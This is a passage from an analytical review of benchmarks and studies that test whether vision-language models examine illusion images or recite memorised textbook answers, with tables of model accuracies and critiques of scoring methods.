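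The researchers asked people to judge some of the images and measured how strong a change had to be for them to detect it about 95% of the time. This threshold matters because some changes may work against the illusion. If the Müller-Lyer line that looks shorter is made slightly longer, the two effects can cancel out, so a person may also call the lines equal. Errors are therefore most informative when people detect the change easily. Many models, including GPT-5, still gave the default answer when changes were well above the human threshold.

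### Guide marks push models towards "same"

On the size illusions, guide marks raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models, by 6 points on average across all 15. They lowered accuracy on the altered figures for 13 models, by an average of 5 points. Sonnet 4.5 gained 4 points on the originals and lost 18 on the altered figures. If models simply had trouble comparing the targets, the marks should have helped with both.

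The marks therefore mostly made the models answer "same" more often. Sun and colleagues conclude that the marks reinforced the models' memory of the figure. This makes sense, because explanations of illusions often add guide lines to prove that two lines are equal, and a model may have learned to associate such marks with equal lines. The dataset has no controls with guide marks, so we can't tell from it whether the marks have the same effect on figures that aren't famous.

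### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

The instruction to set aside prior knowledge had a much larger effect. It told the models to judge "exclusively on direct visual perception" and to consider the evidence for both "equal" and "not equal". The table shows the results for the size illusions.

| Model (2025) | Originals, before | Originals, after | Altered, before | Altered, after | Average, before | Average, after |
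|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 89.3% | 60.3% | 6.8% | 41.4% | 48.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.9% | 53.7% | 30.4% | 51.6% | 51.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 38.8% | 41.1% | 64.0% | 50.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 58.7% | 23.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.6% | 38.0% | 17.4% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 34.3% |

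GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered figures but fell by 84 points on the originals, so its average went down. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had the visual ability all along and that the instruction switched it from memory to vision. But a model that had only changed its preferred answer from "same" to "different" would produce much the same numbers. None of the 15 models averaged more than 55% after the instruction.

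With the same instruction, GPT-5 still got all the original controls right, along with 65% of the altered ones, so it hadn't begun to answer "different" to everything. It said the sizes differed mainly when the inducers were present, as a person fooled by the illusion would. The model may have taken "direct visual perception" as a request to report how the figure looks, or the inducers may have distorted its comparison. Neither explanation would mean that it had started to judge the true sizes accurately.

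The instruction raised both scores for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to weaker memories of the illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers often contradicted each other, so the instruction may simply have made them more consistent.

### Arrowheads without lines

Some images contain only the inducers, the parts of the figure that create the illusion. The Müller-Lyer version shows arrowheads with no lines between them, but the models are still asked whether the two black lines are equally long. GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano and both Gemini models always answered as they would for the complete figure. Sonnet 4.5 did so 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 64%.

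This shows that the arrowheads alone can be enough to trigger the default answer. However, the final answer must be yes or no, so a model can't answer "there are no lines". It might also compare the distances between the arrowheads, which would be equal if the drawing otherwise matches the original. The Ebbinghaus version avoids the second problem because the missing circles leave no sizes to compare. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini still gave the default answer every time, the two Gemini models did so 18% of the time, and all the others never did. Some models may have answered "no" to reject the question, so a "no" doesn't prove that they had no memory of the figure.

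### Larger models and newer models

Within each company's family, the larger models generally had wider gaps on the illusions. GPT-5's gap was 87 points, and GPT-5-Nano's was about −1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 55, and Flash-Lite's was 10. Opus 4.1's was 40 and Sonnet 4.5's was 45, while Haiku 4.5's was −5. These comparisons don't depend on *R*, and they fit the VLMBias finding that larger versions of two open models gave the default answer more often. But the smaller models had nearly the same averages on the illusions as the larger ones, so their narrower gaps don't show that they judged the pictures more accurately.

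The appendix adds four models from 2024, tested only on the size figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87% on the originals to 12% on the altered versions, and GPT-4o fell from 70% to 21%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 20% to 67%, a reversal like Haiku 4.5's, but the formula still gives it an *R* of 1.15, which would narrowly classify it as memory override.

Newer models appear to see figures like these better. In October 2026, Watanabe included a real 10% difference in some drawings without inducers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the correct side at least 99% of the time, and Haiku 5.5 did so 100% of the time with extended thinking and 77% without it. When asked what was physically true of a real illusion, Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. But the textbook answer is correct for those figures, so a model that recites it would also do well. Watanabe did not add real differences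 to the figures with inducers, the combination that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 failed.

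## The DataCV 2026 challenge: attempts to make models notice the change

VI-Probe measures how often models miss an alteration to a familiar figure. The DataCV Workshop (2026) ran a competition to reduce these errors alongside CVPR, a major computer vision conference. In February 2026, it invited teams to take part without retraining the model, and it used classic illusions for the first of two tracks. One of the organisers, Mingyang Li, had also worked on VI-Probe.

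Teams had to get a "fixed, frozen VLM" to answer yes/no questions about original and altered illusions. They could not change the model's weights, but they could write prompts, show it worked examples or give it tools. The test images came out on 24 February and submissions closed on 28 February.

### How the competition scored answers

In a typical question from the *VI Probe* dataset, the model receives an altered Müller-Lyer figure and must output 1 if the two black lines are equally long or 0 if they are not. Here the correct output is 0.

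*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the competition's scoring formulas. They count an image as original if the right answer is "yes" and as altered if it is "no". The final score is the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, so a model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", gets 50%.

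The right answer for an original is always yes, so a tendency to agree with the question could again pass for recitation.

### An agent that draws on the picture

The first-prize entry gave an off-the-shelf VLM a few general image tools for drawing lines, cropping regions, placing regions side by side and viewing a single colour channel. The system prompt specified which tools to use for each type of question. Each tool call produced a new image and left the earlier ones intact, so the model could return to any version or build on it.

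None of the tools was specific to one illusion. The developers report that the system still performed well on the test set, which included figures with an unfamiliar structure, such as Mach bands stacked in a different direction. This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on particular drawings, although the system prompt still relied on human knowledge of which comparison each question needs.

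### Removing the inducers before the model sees them

Zha and colleagues, at the company SF Technology, wrote separate image-processing steps for different illusions. Their program looks for keywords in the question, such as "parallel" or "color", and sorts it into one of seven types. It then alters the picture to weaken or remove the elements that cause the illusion.

For the Ebbinghaus figure, the program keeps only the orange pixels, which removes the surrounding circles. It then mirrors the left half and lays it over the right half, so a ring is visible only if the two remaining circles differ in size. In the Poggendorff figure, a bar hides the middle of a slanted line, and the question is whether the two visible parts line up. The program fits a straight line to the red part and draws a dashed extension across the bar, so the model only has to check whether the extension meets the other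 part.

Three VLMs (Claude Opus, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 Pro) helped design these steps, and about 60% of the final strategies came directly from their proposals. Claude Opus suggested laying one target over the other. A model can evidently suggest a good way to compare two circles and still fail to compare them accurately in the original picture.

The prompts then explain what to look for. The Ebbinghaus prompt, for example, says that a visible ring means the sizes differ. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the researchers found no significant benefit from preprocessing and used only a prompt. That prompt names the illusion, explains which line looks longer and tells the model to answer "not equal" only "if the difference is truly dramatic". This wording favours the textbook answer, which protects accuracy on the originals but risks missing real differences.

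The final system used Claude Opus 4.6 and took the majority answer from five attempts. The table shows how scores on 63 test images, which the researchers labelled themselves, rose as they added components.

| Version | 63-image sample | Official test |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by question type, simple preprocessing and prompt | 77.8% | 56.7% |
| With noise removal for each type | 81.0% | not reported |
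| With the target regions highlighted | 84.1% | not reported |
| With reference lines | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| With anti-illusion prompts and voting | 98.4% | 90.5% |

Zha and colleagues call preprocessing the core driver of the improvement. But on the official test, the refinements to preprocessing added 16.4 points, while the prompts and voting added 17.4. Voting probably contributed only a small part of the 17.4 points, since using five votes instead of one raised accuracy on the sample by 3.4 points.

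The last step may also include a change of model. The team first ran the full pipeline on the test set with GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and later switched to Claude. The paper doesn't identify the model used for each row. If the switch came between the last two rows, some of the 17.4 points are due to Claude rather than the prompts.

The sample is also a poor guide to the official score. The first version scored 21 points higher on the sample than on the official test, a difference too large to be explained by the sample's small size. The researchers also used the sample to compare different numbers of votes, so the 98.4% may partly reflect tuning to those images.

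Claude Opus 4.6 without help scored 62.75% on the sample. Four worked examples raised the score to 66.67%, a request to reason step by step to 68.63%, and general sharpening and contrast enhancement to 74.51%. These percentages correspond to 51 images, not 63, so even the largest gain is only six more correct answers. The results support the claim that general methods help less than the full pipeline, but they aren't enough to rank the general methods reliably.

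### Asking for comparisons instead of measurements

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, left the picture alone and changed only the instructions. Their method, Structured Qualitative Inference, has three parts, all of which the model carries out in a single response:

1. The model must not estimate lengths, angles or counts, because the researchers consider its estimates unreliable. It compares the targets qualitatively instead.
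2. It separates the targets from the background and ignores distractions such as grids and shading.
3. It questions its first judgement and considers the alternative before answering.

The instructions also vary slightly with the question. Those for alignment questions stress the direction of the lines, and those for colour questions tell the model to compare the target surfaces in isolation.

Guo and colleagues do not name the VLM they used. They also report no ablation (a test with one part removed) and no score for the same model without the method, so their result shows how well the whole system did but not whether any of the three parts helped.

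Their one worked example doesn't settle this either. It shows a line partly hidden by an object, as in the Poggendorff figure. The model separates the visible segments from the object, checks that they point the same way, extends them and concludes that they are aligned. This is correct, but it is also the textbook answer, so a model could give it without doing any of these steps. An altered figure with misaligned segments would have been a better demonstration.

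### Two conflicting leaderboards

Guo and colleagues print the scores of nine teams.

| Rank | Team | Altered | Original | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snowpine007 | 61.90% | 81.43% | 71.67% | 19.5 points |
| 2 | sifan077 (Guo and colleagues) | 67.62% | 70.48% | 69.05% | 2.9 points |
| 3 | pepsí | 51.43% | 81.43% | 66.43% | 30.0 points |
| 4 | yiming_zhang | 67.62% | 63.33% | 65.48% | −4.3 points |
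| 5 | charles_chen | 59.05% | 70.00% | 64.52% | 11.0 points |
| 6 | ziq_y | 60.95% | 59.05% | 60.00% | −1.9 points |
| 7 | neeo333 | 34.76% | 83.33% | 59.05% | 48.6 points |
| 8 | goudan | 42.38% | 74.76% | 58.57% | 32.4 points |
| 9 | kishores15 | 59.52% | 54.76% | 57.14% | −4.8 points |

Zha and colleagues report 90.48% on the official test, with 82.38% on altered images and 98.57% on originals. They say this put them second, 0.47 points behind the winner. That can't be the ranking in the table, where Guo and colleagues came second with 69.05% and the winner scored almost 19 points less than Zha and colleagues. Their earlier version, which scored 73.10%, would also have come first in that ranking.

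The prizes support the table. Guo and colleagues received second prize, and Zha and colleagues received none. Third prize went to a paper by Yiming Zhang, Xiongkuo Min and Guangtao Zhai, according to CVF's *The 5th DataCV Workshop and Challenge* (2026), and a team called yiming_zhang is fourth in the table. It is unclear why the third-placed team received no prize.

The 90.48% may still be a genuine score from the competition's website. All the accuracies in the table and the two that Zha and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 210. This suggests that the same system scored both sets, using 420 of the 630 test images. A lead of 0.47 points would then be two images. Zha and colleagues may have been looking at a different ranking, perhaps one with late submissions or different rules about models, but neither paper explains the conflict. The most defensible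 reading is that 71.67% won the competition and 90.48% is the score of one pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6.

The order at the top is also uncertain. The winner got 301 of the 420 images right and Guo and colleagues got 290, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Better looking or more "different" answers?

A team could raise its accuracy on altered images just by making the model say "different" more often. The two sub-scores help to detect this. Suppose a model judges a share *q* of the images correctly by looking, and answers "yes" to the rest with probability *p*. Then

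- accuracy on originals = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*
- accuracy on altered images = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)
- overall score = (1 + *q*)/2
- gap = (1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

The preference *p* affects the gap but cancels out of the overall score. On these assumptions, snowpine007's system looked successfully on 43% of the images and answered "yes" to about two thirds of the others. Guo and colleagues' method looked successfully on 38% and answered "yes" to about half of the others. It got 12 more altered images right than the winner's but 23 fewer originals, so its higher score on altered images is better explained by a weaker preference for "yes" than by more successful looking.

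Guo and colleagues present their similar sub-scores as evidence of robustness. But ziq_y has even more similar sub-scores and an overall score 9 points lower. Similar sub-scores show that a system doesn't favour one answer, but random guessing would also produce them.

The clearest shift is between ziq_y and neeo333. ziq_y scored 26 points higher than neeo333 on the altered images and 24 points lower on the originals, so their overall scores are almost the same. If the test had used only the altered images, ziq_y would seem to have solved much of the problem that neeo333 had not.

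The formula simplifies how models answer. A model may detect a slight difference but require a larger one before it answers "different". Lowering that threshold could raise the overall score without improving the model's ability to detect differences. But if the evidence for a difference follows a bell curve, as psychologists usually assume, the best threshold would raise neeo333's score only from 59% to about 61%. A different threshold therefore can't explain why the winner did so much better.

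A shift towards "different" can't explain Zha and colleagues' result either. Of their system's 40 errors, 37 were "yes" answers to altered images, so it still leaned towards the default answer. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of confirming that an effect is absent. A simpler reason may be that several of their prompts instruct the model to answer "equal" or "the same" unless the difference is clear.

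Their system responds much more accurately to the alterations, but code does much of the image analysis. Once a program has removed the surrounding circles and laid one target over the other, the model no longer has to compare sizes within a familiar figure. Zha and colleagues argue that this complies with the rules because the VLM always makes the final judgement. As evidence about recitation, the result mainly shows that Claude Opus 4.6 can often give the right answer once the picture no longer looks like the famous illusion. It doesn't show that the model has become better at noticing changes in the illusion itself.

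The line-drawing agent is more informative about this, because the model used the tools itself and could always return to the original picture. Its developers found that it could work out positions to the exact pixel and still reach the wrong conclusion from lines it had added. In those cases the model had correctly located the visible evidence, so poor perception is an unlikely cause of the errors.

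The developers also found a strong tendency to answer "yes", which they think comes from training data in which nearly all illusions are unaltered. The winning entry's sub-scores fit this tendency, since it answered "yes" to 38% of the altered images. Compression damage in the image files made the wrong "yes" answers more common, so poor image quality caused some of the errors.

If a model draws an accurate line and then gives the textbook answer, its memory may be overriding the evidence, or it may reason badly about drawings. A matched control, in which the model draws and interprets the same kinds of lines on unfamiliar shapes, would help distinguish these explanations.

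## The instruction ladder: does the question ask what is there or how it looks?

Teams in the DataCV challenge had to say what was physically true of a picture. Other tests ask how a picture looks, and for a real illusion the two questions have different correct answers. In a Müller-Lyer figure whose arrowheads spread outwards from the top line and fold back over the bottom one, the lines are the same length, but the top one looks longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* uses this figure to illustrate how an illusion can persist after the viewer knows the lines are equal.

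Wording also affects how people judge colours. In experiments described in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, observers adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They allowed for the lighting more when they were asked to make the patches look cut from the same paper than when they were asked to make them appear the same.

A model that answers "top" to a vague question may therefore be wrong about the lines or right about how they look. In a November 2026 study, Watanabe, at Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology, asked about the same pictures in eight ways to separate these possibilities.

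### 25 illusions, 300 drawings and eight wordings

The 25 illusions involve geometry, lightness, colour, depth, apparent motion and contours that aren't there. Watanabe drew each in a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the elements that induce the illusion. Each version has four drawings that differ in colour, size and position, for a total of 300 images. The models could not have memorised the drawings, which are new but closely resemble published figures.

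For 13 of the illusions, the model chooses between two sides or answers "same". Reversing the Müller-Lyer figure swaps the arrowheads, so the bottom line looks longer. The other 12 have yes/no questions, such as whether lines look parallel. These have no sides to swap, so the reversed version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

The eight wordings form what Watanabe calls an instruction ladder. The table uses the Müller-Lyer figure as an example.

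| Rung | What the prompt tells the model | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact: the line that should look shorter is slightly longer | Which line looks longer |
| 0 | Nothing | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | Not to be fooled by appearances | Which line looks longer |
| 2 | Nothing | Which line is actually longer |
| 3 | The figure is an illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 4 | It is an illusion of length | Which line looks longer |
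| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 6 | The truth: the lines are the same length | Which line looks longer |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, each with extended thinking off and on. Neither was Anthropic's most capable model. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Sonnet as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. "Off" means the lowest setting a model accepts, since Haiku 5.5 doesn't let users disable reasoning (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). In the "on" setting, Haiku used extended thinking in 99% of calls and Sonnet in only 31%.

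Each wording had three paraphrases, and Watanabe sent each one 16 times. That gives 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting and 460,800 in total. This many answers makes the estimate for each prompt precise, but the study covers only 25 illusions, so Watanabe calculated the uncertainty of the averages by resampling illusions rather than individual answers.

### How reversal cancels a preference for one side

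Suppose a model always answers "top". On a normal Müller-Lyer figure whose top line looks longer, it would seem to report the illusion every time. On the reversed figure, it would never do so. Watanabe's direction measure, *D*, combines the two versions:

*D* = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

The model that always answers "top" gets a *D* of 0.5. A model that always names the side favoured by the inducers gets 1, and one that always names the opposite side gets 0. Suppose a model names a side equally often in both versions, follows the inducers in a share *f* of those answers and picks the same fixed side in the rest. Then *D* = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, so a *D* of 0.85 would mean that the model followed the inducers in 70% of its side answers.

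"Same" answers do not count towards *D*, so *D* measures the direction of an effect but not how often it occurs. A model that answered "same" 95 times and named the illusion side five times would still have a *D* of 1. To limit this problem, Watanabe counts an effect only if at least 10% of the answers name a side.

The yes/no questions need a different measure because their answers don't name a side. For these, Watanabe calculates the stimulus effect:

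Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share of illusion answers on controls

A model that recognises a famous motion illusion may say that both the original and the control move, which gives a Δ of zero. A model that never reports the illusion also has a Δ of zero. With the neutral wording, Δ was close to zero for both the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the scintillating grid, in which dark dots seem to flash where lines cross. The models nearly always said that the rings seem to move, with or without the inducers, and almost never gave the illusion answer for either version of the grid.

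### The answers change with the question

The table compares the question about the physical fact with the question about appearance. An effect counts as stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for *D* is entirely above 0.5 or the interval for Δ is entirely above zero. The two *D* values for Sonnet with thinking off are averages of the per-figure values.

| Model (October 2026) | Illusion answers, physical question | Illusion answers, truth stated | *D*, neutral wording | *D*, truth stated | Stimulus-driven effects, truth stated |
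|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer when asked what was physically there, but it usually did when asked how the figure looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth. Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, or giving its type or name, did not reduce these answers either. Warning them not to be fooled did reduce them, especially with thinking on. A model could reasonably take that warning as a request for the truth, although the question still asks how the picture looks.

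This sensitivity to wording makes it more plausible that GPT-5 treated VI-Probe's instruction to rely on direct visual perception as a question about appearance. But Watanabe tested other models, so the ladder results do not confirm this.

### The average *D* hides large differences between figures

Sonnet's *D* of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) is not typical of the individual figures. For eight of the 13 two-sided illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures, *D* was at least 0.98, meaning Sonnet followed the inducers almost every time. For the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal figures, *D* was about 0.5, meaning its answers showed no consistent direction.

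A *D* of 0.5 doesn't rule out recitation. In the usual drawing of the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie across a pair of converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. A model that had memorised "the upper line looks longer" would give that answer to the reversed version too, where it is wrong. *D* can't distinguish this memorised answer from a simple preference for the top.

Haiku's average *D* with thinking off is also misleading. *D* was 0.99 for the Shepard tables, two identical tabletops that look different in shape, and 0.01 for colour contrast, but the average of 0.55 suggests that the inducers had little effect. Haiku nearly always named the wrong side for colour contrast, so its answers must have depended on the picture, because a fixed preference for one side would have given 0.5.

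With thinking on, Haiku's *D* for colour contrast rose from 0.01 to 1.00. This is hard to explain if the answer only reflects a distortion in how the model processes the image, because the visual encoder receives the same picture with or without thinking. Thinking may instead let Haiku recall how people see the figure, or work out which background belongs to which patch.

Some effects also became stronger when the prompt stated the truth. In the Munker-White illusion, stripes make identical colours look different. With thinking on, Haiku's stimulus effect for this illusion rose from 0.13 with the neutral wording to 0.73 with the truth stated. Knowing that two colours are identical shouldn't make them look more different. The statement may have helped Haiku recognise the illusion and recall its usual description, though the prompt's "even so" may also have made it more likely to report a difference.

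### A false fact the models could contradict

On rung −1, the prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure falsely states that the bottom line is slightly longer and then asks, "Even so, which line looks longer?" When the models picked a side, they mostly chose the top line, with *D* between 0.81 and 0.87 across the two-sided illusions. At first, this suggested that the figure had influenced the answers more than the text did.

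However, the false statement always names the side opposite the illusion, so it changes sides when the figure is reversed. A model that merely contradicted the statement would therefore have a *D* of 1. Reversing the figure can't detect this, but the controls can, because their prompts name a side at random. On the controls, Haiku with thinking off contradicted the statement in 69% of its side answers, apparently because it took "even so" to signal a contrast. Sonnet agreed with the statement in 84% of its side answers, so contradiction does not explain why it named the illusion side when the inducers were present.

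### Five figures that draw the illusion answer without the illusion

The clearest signs of recitation come from controls that keep a famous figure's overall shape but should not produce the illusion. The Fraser spiral consists of circles that look like a spiral because of a twisted pattern. When the twist was removed, the models still called the figure a spiral. They also said that altered versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered. For these three controls, 94% to 100% of answers in every setting reported the illusion.

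The models also reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of answers about the Kanizsa control, in which the cut-out parts of the surrounding shapes face outwards. Sonnet with thinking on reported one for only about half of the images that do contain the illusory triangle. In summaries of their thinking from a preliminary test, the models identified the famous figure and its usual answer before giving their own.

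Poor perception may still explain some of these errors. The Pinna-Brelstaff control differs from the original only in the pattern of light and dark on its elements, which a model may not detect. The Kanizsa control is better evidence of recitation because the direction of the cut-outs is much easier to see.

The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, consists of still discs that seem to turn in a direction set by the order of their light and dark parts. People see no movement in the control, but in every setting 92% to 100% of the models' answers were that it rotated. With the illusion present, Haiku named the same direction for every version, while Sonnet with thinking on nearly always named the direction people would see, with a *D* of 0.99 at the neutral wording. Sonnet's answer that the discs turn may have come from recognizing the figure, and its choice of direction from the order of light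 and dark.

### Why reciting can pass both questions

Watanabe gives three reasons to doubt that all the answers are remembered facts. The drawings were new, the answers changed when the inducers changed sides, and the models could detect real differences of 10% in drawings without inducers. But Watanabe concedes that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't distinguish this from a perceptual effect like the one in humans.

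A model can memorise both the facts about an illusion and how it looks. A textbook explains that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length and that the one with outward arrowheads looks longer. A model that knows this can answer both questions just by finding the outward arrowheads, without comparing the lines. The table compares this imaginary model with two others. In the first two columns, the top line has the outward arrowheads. It also has them in the last column, where it really is longer.

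| Imaginary model | Illusion: which is actually longer? | Illusion: which looks longer? | Reversed: which looks longer? | Real difference with arrowheads: which is actually longer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lines accurately and knows how people see them | Same | Top | Bottom | Top |
| Recites the rule about outward arrowheads | Same | Top | Bottom | Same |
| Recites "the lines are equal, but the top one looks longer" | Same | Top | Top | Same |

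Reversing the figure identifies a model that has memorised a position, but not one that has memorised the rule. Only the last question distinguishes a model that knows the rule from one that compares the lines. Watanabe's images do not combine inducers with real differences, as VI-Probe's do.

Answering that the lines are equal but that one looks longer suggests that a model uses some knowledge about illusions. A single estimate of the lengths, whether accurate or distorted by the arrowheads, would support only one of those answers, so the other would need another source. The model could also hold both an accurate and a distorted estimate, but one-word answers can't show whether it does.

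Sonnet's near-perfect score looks less like ordinary perception when compared with people's answers to a similar physical question. Shinozaki and colleagues asked people about the actual features of real illusions. For 37.5% of the images, the most common answer was the illusory one, and people often made this mistake with colours. Sonnet may compare colours and lengths more precisely than people do, or it may have learned that things in famous illusions are really the same.

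The same study came closer to the missing test with its lookalikes, which have both inducers and a real difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still denied most of these differences when the prompt changed. With one worked example, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 10% of the lookalikes and Claude 3.5 for 11%. With instructions to evaluate their own reasoning, the figures were 21% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5.

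Claude 3.5 also usually denied real differences when the inducers were absent, so the word "actual" in a question may be enough to prompt the answer "same". Watanabe's data can test this in the newer models. For 11 illusions, two of the four controls contain a real difference, which makes 22 images. Watanabe asked every version of the question about every image, so there are 22 × 3 × 16 = 1,056 answers per setting to the physical question about these controls. The paper reports results only for the neutral wording, but the released data include all the responses. If Sonnet called the unequal lines "same" when asked which was actually longer, its success on the illusions would be weak evidence that it had compared anything. Naming the longer line would not rule out recitation when the arrowheads are present.

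The missing condition could be based on an experiment with people. In *Global and local perceptual style, field-independence, and central coherence*, participants saw a line with arrowheads above a plain line and had to say whether the plain line was the same length, shorter or longer. When the lengths differed, they differed by about 5%. Some lines of different lengths looked equal because the arrowheads cancelled the real difference. If each length appeared equally often, a model that always recited "same" would get only a third of the answers right. Larger differences could then show whether its answers ever begin to depend on the lines' actual lengths.

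### Photographs without a standard answer

In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (July 2026), Zhao, Lyu and colleagues avoided classic figures because models may have memorised the answers. Their benchmark, IllusionReasoning, has 650 unedited photographs that are misleading at first glance. One shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side.

The more than 3,000 questions fall into three types. Detection questions are yes/no questions about physical facts, such as whether there is a real grey convertible in the scene. Description questions are open-ended. Reasoning questions give the model the truth and the mistaken impression, and ask what causes the mistake. The table shows accuracy for four leading models, as judged by GPT-4o.

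| Model (2026) | Thinking | Detection | Description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Off | 65.3% | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 67.8% | 56.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 64.5% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 68.2% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| Seed-2.0 | Off | 58.5% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Seed-2.0 | On | 62.9% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | 68.0% | 45.5% | 57.3% |
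| Qwen3.5-397B | On | 64.7% | 48.0% | 61.8% |

If yes and no are equally common, guessing would get half of the detection questions right, so these models did only moderately better than chance. Sonnet 5.5 did far better on Watanabe's physical question. This difference would make sense if knowing that the answer is usually "same" helps with classic figures, since the photographs have no such standard answer. But photographs of real scenes are also visually more complex, and the two studies tested different models.

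The photographs don't completely rule out memory either. Zhao and colleagues found them through search engines, along with descriptions of what the uploader first saw and what was really there. Models may have been trained on the same web pages. The researchers limited the overlap with two earlier benchmarks, but that doesn't address this problem. They also made no altered versions of the photographs, so the scores can't show how often a model recites a remembered answer.

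Zhao and colleagues argue that too much thinking can harm performance on simple reasoning tasks. They base this on a multiple-choice task in which models select the causes of an illusion from five categories. Thinking lowered the scores of all four open-weight models by 2 to 6 points but raised those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.0. Thinking raised all seven models' scores on the open-ended reasoning questions. Some of that gain may come from the marking rules, which accept an answer with several explanations if one is right.

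The researchers also conclude that a model's size does not determine its performance. This is true across different companies' models, but within the InternVL3.5 family, accuracy rose steadily from 27.3% for the smallest model to 47.5% for the largest. On VI-Probe's classic figures, larger models mostly had wider gaps and about the same averages. Size may therefore help more when there is no famous answer to recall.

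Zhao and colleagues also asked models to describe the photographs without specifying whether they wanted the first impression or the truth. About 30% to 60% of the descriptions, depending on the model, supported neither. Most of these left out the misleading part of the picture and described less important details. The researchers suggest that training may reward such answers because they contain no mistakes.

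## Taking the picture away: how much can be answered without looking?

If the answer to a question about a famous illusion is nearly always "same", a model may not need the picture. The blind test checks this by asking the question without the image and comparing the model's score with that of random guessing. A blind score well above chance means the text gives some answers away or the model remembers the items.

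A blind score near chance is less informative. It shows that the model couldn't get the answer from the text, but not that it will examine the picture when it has one. A model that recites an answer only after recognising a famous picture will also score near chance, because the picture that would prompt the answer is missing.

### Illusion questions that give themselves away

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as six-fingered hands. The blind model was the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with vision disabled. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which received the pictures. The bottom row weights the six categories equally.

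| Category | Random choice | GPT-4 Turbo, no image | GPT-4o, with image | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion illusions | 32.69% | 87.95% | 20.13% | 100.00% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 29.63% | 61.11% | 90.86% | 98.75% |
| Gestalt illusions (finding the odd one out) | 23.08% | 35.04% | 22.39% | 96.58% |
| Colour illusions | 28.36% | 25.87% | 29.25% | 85.57% |
| Other illusions | 32.56% | 24.81% | 60.93% | 91.47% |
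| Anomalies | 28.45% | 2.85% | 35.31% | 87.45% |
| Average | 29.13% | 39.61% | 43.44% | 93.30% |

The motion category consists of still pictures that seem to move, and one of the questions is "Is the image moving or pulsing?" Anyone who knows that still pictures don't move can answer it without looking. Hou and colleagues reversed some of the yes/no questions at random, so a model that always answers "no" will get some wrong, but a model that can interpret the wording can still answer correctly without the image.

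Random choice is too low a baseline here because every question includes the option "Not Sure", which is never correct. A model that ignores that option would get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's 87.95% is still far above that.

Of the 23 model setups that received the pictures, 16 did worse on the motion questions than GPT-4 Turbo did without them. Some of the 16 may have reported how the pictures look, an ambiguity that Watanabe's instruction ladder addresses. Right and wrong answers to the motion questions are therefore both poor evidence of whether a model looked at the picture. When Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step, its score on these questions rose from 78.97% to 93.72%. They found that the model improved by assuming that images are static, not by analyzing the picture.

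A geometric question such as "Are the line segments near A and B equal in length?" hints at a famous illusion, as did the questions for some of Ullman's controls. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.11%, which shows that such wording alone is often enough to guess the textbook answer.

The score of 2.85% on anomalies is informative because it is far below chance. If the question is how many fingers a hand has and the hand has six, a blind model that answers "five" is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo may also have chosen "Not Sure" on many of these questions, and the published scores don't separate the two kinds of error.

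### Established benchmarks without their images

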